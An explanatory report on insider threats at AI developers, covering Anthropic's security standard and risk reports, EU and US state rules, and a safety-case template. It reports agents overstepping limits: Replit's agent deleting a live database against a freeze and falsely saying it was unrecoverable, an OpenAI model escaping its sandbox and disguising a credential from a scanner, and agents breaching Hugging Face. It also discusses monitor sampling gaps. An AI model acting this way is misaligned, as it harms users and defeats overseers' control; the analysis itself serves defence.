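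The labels "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. An unskilled researcher who is allowed to work with the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker on the sales team counts as a basic one. The definitions also overlap, since a researcher who could request access but has none today fits both. The sensible reading is that this researcher is out of scope, because otherwise the words "can request" would be redundant.

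Anthropic first activated ASL-3 that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed the stricter level, but it narrowed the standard just before applying it. The company may have realized that its controls could not meet the original commitment and corrected it, which is better than leaving a false commitment in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or whether the company weakened the standard so that it could meet it.

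The standard's reasons do not fully support the change. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic because testing should confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That is plausible for a government with its own weapons scientists, but the reasoning does not extend to a disgruntled researcher, who might publish the weights or sell them to the groups that the standard is meant to keep out.

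Staff whom the standard excludes still face controls, including a physical security key and the time-limited, colleague-approved access already described. But because these staff are excluded, Anthropic does not claim the controls would be enough to stop them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee acting alone, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, despite the similar names.

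### What version 3.0 recommends and what Anthropic plans

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company argues that if one careful developer stops to build defences while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In an appendix, it commits to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

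Anthropic's recommendations address insiders with the highest access at one threshold, which it calls automated R&D. A model reaches this threshold when it could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. The working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone's ability to get round it, "up to and including the company's CEO".

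The recommendation covers more people and more kinds of harm than the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of the weights. An insider could also do harm without copying any files, by misusing an internal tool that has fewer restrictions than the public product or by secretly modifying a model. Version 3.0 recommends that developers prepare for both.

Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold includes doing ambitious security research, testing its models' behaviour and attacking its own safeguards more effectively. The part that mentions insiders is a plan to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. That part does not mention the chief executive. Anthropic publishes the details of such plans in a roadmap and describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

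Anthropic's recommendations are less strict at the lower thresholds. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". For models that could help expert teams make new and much worse weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which requires extensive insider controls. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation on insiders and accepted that a company's plans can differ from the rules it wants for everyone.

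Anthropic revised the policy twice more in April 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the two-years-in-one test refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments. By August, Anthropic had reworded its thresholds for new weapons and for automated R&D.

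### Four people under three versions

The table shows how the three main texts apply to a recruiter with no access to the weights, a researcher who can request it, a technician at a cloud provider that runs Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive.

| Person | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 recommendation, once a model can automate R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Not excluded, unless a highly sophisticated insider compromised by a state | In scope, unless compromised by a state | Covered |
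| Researcher | Not excluded, with the same exception | Out of scope | Covered |
| Cloud technician | Not excluded by name | Disputed | Probably covered, as one of the "other insiders" |
| Chief executive | Not excluded, with the same exception | Out of scope if able to request access, otherwise in scope | Covered by name |

A weakness of version 2.2 is that it defines insiders by access alone. The IAEA also counts authority and knowledge as advantages. Under version 2.2, a chief executive with no login for the weights would be a basic insider, in the same class as the recruiter, but could tell the person who approves access requests to approve one.

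### Criticism of the 2025 exclusion

People objected to the new footnote online, partly because nobody outside the company could tell how many people it excluded. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people can request access. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a group of 500 has an almost 5% chance a year of containing at least one hostile insider, compared with 0.2% for a group of 20. Excluding 20 people would leave a modest gap that careful vetting might narrow, but an exclusion of 500 would cover much of the technical staff.

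A second dispute concerned the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all offer Claude through their cloud services. One critic took Anthropic's explanation to mean that people at these companies who necessarily have authority over the machines, perhaps including the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind, count as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, if one of them copied the weights of a competitor's model, it would apparently not be a security incident. The critic conceded that such people might number only in the tens. The critic overstated what "out of scope" means, since Anthropic could still treat the copying as theft and go to court, but was right that few readers would have guessed from the policy that its threat model might exclude executives at rival developers.

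Another reading is that cloud staff are not insiders, because the policy deals with vendors and "third-party environments" separately. The text gives this reading some support, since Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. But partners only have to meet the same standard as Anthropic. If that standard does not cover an Anthropic engineer with access to the weights, it probably does not cover a Google engineer with the same access. Under either reading, the policy may therefore not cover the technician.

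Critics also asked what happens when an outsider hacks an insider. Anthropic's list of attack routes begins with compromising employees' laptops and phones, and criminal hackers are in scope, so ASL-3 is meant to stop a gang that steals a researcher's credentials. If the gang bribes the researcher instead, the researcher is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. Coercion is harder to classify, because the list also includes attackers who force employees to help. In all three cases, the logs could record the same approved person opening the same files, and the second approver would be the main obstacle.

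An Anthropic representative in the debate did not accept that the company was failing to meet its commitments, and the two sides did not settle the matter. Anthropic has the better case on the wording of version 2.2, because that version stated the exclusion. The complaint that the exclusion was too wide, and hard to understand without following a footnote, still stands.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

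Under version 3.0 Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It again excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as before, and explains more frankly that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The recommendation about chief executives did not yet apply, because Anthropic judged that none of its models could automate R&D. In a survey of 16 technical staff, nobody thought that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, could replace even an entry-level researcher within three months.

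In February 2026 Anthropic therefore addressed privileged insiders in a recommendation for the future, but its current protections still excluded them. The version 2.2 column in the table above still fairly described what the company had committed to stopping.

Anthropic's documents did not cover some deliberate misuse by staff, such as an employee instructing an internal model to corrupt the company's safety research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 10 February, leaves out threats that centrally involve people intending harm. The Risk Report also treats sabotage as something a model does autonomously, and its account of weight security leaves out staff with access. Its chapter on automated R&D does consider people who use AI to upset the balance of power, but rates the danger very low because the models are not capable enough. Each of these limits on scope is reasonable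 by itself.

This matters because staff have access to models that the public does not. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, meaning one without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. It almost never openly refused, except in rare cases involving suicide methods or the handling of model weights. Anthropic was checking whether the model would secretly sabotage its work and found little sign that it did. A malicious insider would benefit from the lack of refusals without having to steal any weights.

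### Contractors without filters

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer could defend against such insiders and the most capable states. It also expected theft of model weights to become harder to prevent, partly because it was adding computing capacity from suppliers with uneven security. As Anthropic closes other ways to copy a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, which should increase what a thief would pay an employee.

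The most serious disclosure about insiders concerned contractors with no access to the model weights. AI companies hire these contractors, usually through outside vendors, to talk to their models and rate the answers. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI programs, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people used the platforms during that period and generated around 133 million exchanges (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody received a warning.

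The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. It wrote that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got hired, for instance as a tester paid to provoke dangerous answers. Getting hired to talk to an unfiltered model was evidently much easier than getting a trained person hired to reach the weights, which RAND had rated as difficult for anyone but a capable state.

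Anthropic then had another model check every message people sent during the eleven months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

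The review is reassuring but not conclusive, because a patient contractor could have split a long project into many short, innocent-looking conversations. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges with the models, which is plenty for such a project. To detect this, reviewers would have to examine all of each contractor's requests together, not just judge each conversation separately.

The same platforms also had a more ordinary failure of access control, which Anthropic again depended on an outsider to notice. In April 2026, the outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the report. Nobody took weights or customer data.

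Anthropic had excluded privileged researchers explicitly in writing, so critics could dispute that decision, but it left out 50,000 contractors without noticing. In August it wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but anyone who had relied on the February rating had relied on an incomplete threat model.

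### Logging all critical work by January 2027

Anthropic says it already monitors its servers and staff devices for malicious insiders. A separate system checks what AI agents do inside the company. In February, an AI supervisor reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude's coding tool produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered them, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts. The supervisor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in a test that Anthropic described as an early pilot.

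The August report gave more detail on coverage, and ai.rud.is lists the rates. One monitor examined 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If a monitor samples each request independently with probability *q*, the chance that it sees at least one of *k* harmful requests is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

For misuse that takes 50 requests, the chance that at least one is sampled is almost 100% at a sampling rate of 25%, and under 10% at 0.2%. At the lower rate, it takes about 350 requests to reach a 50% chance. The monitor must then also recognise the sampled request as harmful. An employee who knows which traffic is sampled lightly could deliberately use that traffic for misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted report.

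Some employees' use of AI was neither logged nor monitored. In one incident, such an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The employee was at most careless, but a malicious one would have had the same freedom and could have avoided deleting anything colleagues would miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) describes wider monitoring of agents and controls to keep employees from accidentally running them with weaker safeguards.

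Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a larger plan, which aims to move the company towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". This would address a failure at Google, where records of Linwei Ding's uploads went unexamined for over a year.

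Reading everything brings back the problem of false alarms. If the system reviewed 2,000 people every working day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, security staff would have 20 innocent people to investigate each day. At 0.1% they would have two, which a small team could manage. Employees would also have to accept that software reads nearly all their work, and a company that depends on them to raise concerns must make sure it does not treat a complaint about management as concerning behaviour.

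Anthropic has changed its roadmap since February, postponing a research project on extreme security by four and a half months, dropping a planned goal on data retention and retiring one on its models' values. The log of changes up to 19 October 2026 shows no change to the January deadline for monitoring. In the same update, the company reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from the approved weights, which could expose an insider who secretly swapped models. It also added goals on the physical security of data centres, due in July 2027, but these are relevant to the cloud technician's position only where Anthropic runs the building itself.

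### Treating the chief executive as a possible threat

American nuclear regulators once required plants to plan for a hostile employee "in any position". Version 3.0 extends this idea to the head of an AI company, and the case for doing so depends on whose work future models could replace. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work without refusing. The leaders of an AI company might have such systems before anyone else, could direct them in secret, and might build in a hidden loyalty that later versions inherit.

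The argument also applies on a smaller scale. A chief executive who wants to misuse a model today has to ask engineers, any of whom may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI does most of the engineering, fewer people can object. Executives can also appoint the head of security, grant exceptions and decide who sees the logs. RAND's SL3 requires a senior executive to approve a full copy of the weights, but this precaution works only if the executive is honest.

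The most obvious objection to the case for controls over executives is that it rests on a forecast. In February Anthropic thought its models were far from automating its own research, while ordinary theft by staff has already happened at other companies. A security team with limited money could reasonably address the risk from researchers before the risk from the chief executive. But Anthropic now considers it plausible that its models will reach the automated R&D threshold as soon as early 2027, and controls over executives would take time to negotiate and build.

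A more practical objection is that a company needs someone who can act quickly in an emergency, for example to shut down a model that is attacking other people's computers. Controls can allow for this by letting one executive stop a model or withdraw access, while requiring several people's approval to remove a model's safeguards, change its training in secret or copy its weights.

Deciding who should enforce such rules is harder. Security staff who report to the chief executive may not dare to refuse an order, and anyone with the power to overrule the chief executive becomes a highly privileged insider too. If a government agency held that power, its leaders could also abuse it. Dividing the power among a board, outside reviewers and staff with protected ways to report would make abuse harder, but it would also slow decisions.

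Anthropic has parts of such an arrangement. In early 2026 it widened the channels for employees to report breaches of the policy and updated its rules against retaliation. Its trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. In August, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that the trust had not yet done so and recommended that it do so next time. The published report did include a review by a Claude model, which had searched the company's internal messages, documents and code. The review called the section it covered largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for withholding one informative incident entirely. Anthropic published the criticism, but it had also chosen and trained the reviewer and decided what it could read, so the model's review could not replace one by someone outside the chief executive's control.

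## What laws, the EU code of practice and other developers' policies say about insiders

Anthropic chose to exclude privileged staff from the threats its security standard covers, and it can change that on its own. Lawmakers could instead require every developer to defend against privileged insiders. The European Union has partly done this through a voluntary code. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

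### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to do this, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement then focuses on whether the company follows the code. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties on systemic risk.

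The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders. But it does not specify how much access those insiders have, so a developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a goal like Anthropic's, which covers threats from a recruiter but not from a researcher who can access the weights.

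Appendix 4.4 of the code lists four measures against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased model weights or to the systems that control that access
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to keep a model from copying itself out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

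The list includes sandboxes because the appendix also covers "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Exfiltration means taking data out of a system without permission. The code is unusual in covering models, since most official definitions of an insider cover only people.

The measures against people are less extensive. The background checks are meant to stop insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", meaning people who apply for a job in order to steal. RAND's experts thought a criminal gang would find it much harder to plant someone than to bribe an existing employee, and a check at hiring does little to prevent bribery. The appendix sets no interval for repeating the checks. Inspecting the training data would also miss an intern who alters shared code, as one at ByteDance allegedly did, or an employee who rewrites a chatbot's instructions.

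Other parts of the code fill some of these gaps. Developers must authorise each person who has access to unreleased weights and review the authorisations at least every six months, whereas American nuclear plants re-approve their access lists every 31 days. Developers must also keep a register of every copy of the weights, limit how many people can reach them without going through a restricted interface, and carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing". The testing requirement is demanding, since RAND recommends integrity tests only from its fourth security level up. The code is more lenient on outside security reviews, which a developer needs only if its own expertise is inadequate.

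A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution to the Commission's AI Office. This flexibility is reasonable because companies' computer systems differ greatly, provided that somebody at the AI Office can judge the substitute.

A larger gap is misuse without theft. The code's security duties cover unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of a model. An employee who is authorised to use a helpful-only model and asks it how to make a weapon does none of these. The developer would have to address this under the code's general duty to keep the risks of using a model acceptable, which lists no measures for staff.

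### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. These include protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties", and managing catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use.

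New York's version, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, imposes nearly the same duties, with summaries going to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Privately held developers will also have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. This could help officials notice an investor trying to gain influence over a developer, which RAND identified as one of the routes to the weights.

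Neither law sets a minimum level of protection. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies must describe their precautions and comply with their own plan, however modest. A developer could apparently write that it does not defend its weights against staff who have access to them, and still comply. Promising less might even be legally safer, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. By contrast, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU code as "a minimum standard of practice".

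Publishing a framework still has some value. A developer that narrowed its framework today, as Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change was material. Both states also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can therefore enforce a promise to vet staff once the developer has published it in its framework.

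The definitions leave out some of what insiders do. If an employee copied a leading model's weights and sold them, the developer would have to report the theft to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it resulted in death or injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident in this way while revising the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with a biological or chemical weapon, whoever asks for the help, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. It would apparently not cover an attack in which an engineer carefully directed the model.

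California protects some employees who report danger. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The company's directors and officers see the complaints every quarter, but the company does not have to show an officer accused of wrongdoing the complaint about them. This exception is the closest either California or New York comes to treating an executive as a possible threat. Lawmakers removed contractors from California's protections. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections and does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

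| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Staff named | Employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights | Internal parties who could change or transfer unreleased weights | As in California |
| Executives named | Not as possible attackers | Only as possible subjects of a complaint | No |
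| AI agents named | Models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage | Models that get round oversight | As in California |
| Vetting or re-vetting | Background checks with no set interval for repeats, and periodic integrity tests | None | None |
| Evidence | A report on the Security Goal and the measures taken to meet it | A published framework and summaries of internal risk assessments | As in California |
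| Who checks | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and the attorney general can sue | A new state office receives summaries, and the attorney general can sue |
| Insiders | Included | Included as a subject to describe | Included as a subject to describe |

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The developers' own policies matter more under the state laws than under the EU code, because a company has to follow the policy it publishes to comply with those laws. Anthropic's policy excludes privileged insiders for now, but OpenAI's includes insiders in principle. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI asks for safeguards that hold up against malicious people, "either internal or external", as well as against misaligned models, according to the passage Delaney and colleagues quote.

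According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework requires security controls for a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, but requires safeguards against misuse only when OpenAI deploys the model externally. If so, an employee who misuses the model inside the company may not face any safeguards designed to prevent that, although one who tries to steal it would. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the higher "Critical" threshold.

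That omission became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These measures target models, though better monitoring could also expose a person who misuses one.

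In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The document has a section on managing security risk. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Under SB 53, a company's practices are enforceable only if it writes them into its published framework.

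Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, treated AI models as possible insiders in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. Delaney and colleagues quote a passage on internal deployments with "significant risk of the model undermining human control". The passage is about a model that disobeys, and precautions against that do not necessarily work against an employee whose instructions the model obeys. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed commitments to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. The commitments cover the period when only staff can use the model, but each company decides whether to count staff among the risks.

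### Means, motive and opportunity

Because the laws specify little about what a report on internal risk should contain, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a template in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues designed it to suit the EU code and both state laws. They want each developer to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that using a model internally is acceptably safe.

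The developer makes separate arguments about rogue staff and misbehaving AI. The harms it considers are sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model weights. Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity, which must all be present for harm to occur. Means are the abilities needed to do the harm and hide it, motive is the inclination to do it, and opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the permissions and monitoring in place.

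| | Human insiders | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Trials of how much internal models help with weapons compared with public ones, scores on dangerous tasks, and resistance to attempts to get round refusals | Scores on research and programming tasks, ability to notice tests, and ability to hide reasoning |
| Motive | Background checks before hiring, breaches of security rules, and numbers of people flagged | Behaviour in tests that seem unmonitored, cheating on tasks, and past misbehaviour |
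| Opportunity | Access rules, counts of staff at each level of access, logging, approval by several people, and tests of the defences | Permissions, code put into use without human review, and how often monitors catch planted sabotage |

Developers would separately count the employees and contractors who can use versions with reduced safety filters, such as helpful-only models. This is perhaps the most useful number in the template, because it is easy to collect and hard to dispute. Collecting it could have drawn attention to Anthropic's contractors with unfiltered access, though the company would also have had to check the filter settings.

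Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken as models improve, and think that arguments from motive will eventually matter most. That is a problem when assessing human insiders, because evidence about their motives is poor. The template has a question about background checks before hiring, but none about whether the company repeats them and none specifically about executives. It also leaves out insiders who do harm without using the company's models, such as by hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

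### The template applied to an imagined developer

Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees and 300 contractors will use a new model internally for six weeks before releasing it. The model is more capable than anything the company has released, so under the template it needs a safety case. All 1,300 people can use the ordinary version. Sixty of them, 40 employees and 20 contractors, can use a helpful-only version for testing. Twenty-five can retrain the model, and 12 can access the weights.

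The developer runs a trial to measure how much internal access adds to an insider's means. Volunteers with the ordinary version do no better at a demanding virology task than volunteers with the best public model, because the ordinary version refuses to help. Volunteers with the helpful-only version do much better. The developer can then argue that most of its staff gain little from internal access, but not the 60 who can use the helpful-only version.

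The evidence on motive is weak. All 60 people passed a background check before they were hired, but for some that was six years ago. During the quarter, the security team flagged three people for breaking rules and cleared all three, which could mean that they were harmless or that the inquiry was superficial.

The case therefore depends on opportunity. The company logs every conversation with the helpful-only version, and two people must approve any copy of the weights. It also gives outside testers an employee's credentials and asks them to misuse or steal the model without being noticed. The company catches all 20 of their attempts.

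This sounds conclusive but is not. If the defences really missed 14% of attempts, the chance of catching all 20 would still be

0.86^20 ≈ 5%.

By the usual statistical standard, the test rules out only a miss rate above about 14%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the company would have to catch about 300 attempts in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made and how varied those attempts were.

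In the AI part of the template, the developer reports that the model can do most of the developer's programming tasks, that it tried to switch off a log in one of 400 tests in which it seemed to be unobserved, and that about 30% of the code it writes goes into use without human review. The developer has to explain why that one test is not a warning. A malicious engineer could also exploit the lack of review by telling the model to write harmful code and letting it through. The template asks about unreviewed code only in the AI part, so an official who read only the insider part would miss this risk.

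In the fourth week, the developer gives 40 more contractors access to the helpful-only version. More people now have the opportunity to misuse it, so the template calls for an updated safety case within 14 days. The state laws would let the company wait until its next regular summary. Writing the update might lead the company to restrict the contractors to a supervised testing tool, but no official could use SB 53 to order this merely because the risk seemed too high.

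### What a confidential annex protects

Delaney and colleagues want developers to send the insider part to regulators as a separate confidential annex and to publish a summary of the AI part. They argue that details of access rules, monitoring and vetting would help a malicious employee, and note that companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason. For example, the sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 report could help such an employee because they show which internal traffic the company watches least.

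Secrecy protects less against the most privileged insiders. The engineer who runs the monitoring already knows what it samples, and colleagues they talk to may know too. A confidential annex mainly keeps the information from less privileged staff and from outsiders looking for someone to recruit. The public part could also reveal some of this information. If the same software monitors people and AI agents, a developer that publishes how often it catches misbehaving agents also gives its staff some idea of their own chances of being caught. Delaney and colleagues would allow developers to redact such details.

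The annex is a valuable target, because one government office would hold descriptions of the weak points of several leading developers. California and New York partly address this risk by limiting which officials may read reports on internal use and by exempting the reports from public-records requests.

But nobody outside the regulator can check a developer's confidential claims. Critics could attack Anthropic's exclusion of privileged staff because Anthropic had published it. If the company had put it in a confidential annex, customers and rival developers would have assumed that its security standard covered everyone. Only officials could have criticized the exclusion, and they may lack the staff or expertise to do so. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Delaney and colleagues themselves warn that the regulator's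 ability to assess reports limits how useful they are.

American nuclear plants also keep their security plans secret, but the rule requiring them to plan for an internal threat is public, as are the intervals at which they must recheck their staff. The regulator must approve each plan. Confidentiality is harder to accept under SB 53, which sets no public minimum and gives no official the power to reject an inadequate plan.

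Developers could publish more without helping a thief. They could state whether privileged staff are in scope, how many people have each kind of access, how often they repeat background checks, and whether outsiders have tested the defences. Someone trying to recruit an insider would learn little from knowing that 60 people can use a helpful-only model, since they would still have to find out who those people are. Developers could keep the monitor's blind spots, the rules that trigger an alert and individual test results in the annex.

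## AI agents that caused harm with or beyond their permissions

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a series of actions with little human input. Like an employee, it needs permissions, so someone has to decide which files it may open, which systems it may change and whether it may use the internet. In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit did damage with permissions it already held. In 2026 agents at OpenAI gained access that nobody had given them, and models at Anthropic broke into real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly.

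### A deleted database at Replit

Replit's agent builds and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it on an application with a live database. He told the agent to freeze the code and make no more changes without his approval. It deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

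Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. It also promised to make it easier to restore from backups and to add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

The agent had no barrier to get past, because it had standing access to the live data and the freeze was only an instruction in a chat. If software can be an insider, this agent was one to Lemkin's business, like a contractor who has the administrator's password and has been asked not to use it. The Anthropic agent that deleted other people's computing jobs on a shared cluster was in much the same position.

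### Results posted on GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It worked in a sandbox and was told to post its results only on Slack. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one found a weakness in it after about an hour. It then published its speedrun method on GitHub, following the contest's rules instead of its instructions.

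OpenAI, to which the model was an insider, lost the most. Staff closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The secret was minor, but a company can't take back a research idea once its rivals have read it. On another task, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential so a security scanner would not recognise it.

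OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately and can pause the work. It then restored limited access. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards missed only acts that OpenAI judged low-severity. In one, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing resources for no good reason. Few security teams would call that minor if an employee had done it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the company appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

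### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but it could fetch software from a shared internal store, and many test runs used the same credential for this.

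From May, agents used that credential to leave one another messages in the store, which required no break-in. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the store that nobody had given them, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. Staff rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new test runs and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed, and used them to break into the company between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of its production server workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

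Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. It also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in the company's research systems, where agents had also gained administrator access. A day later, the staff found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

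The agents also misused an account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

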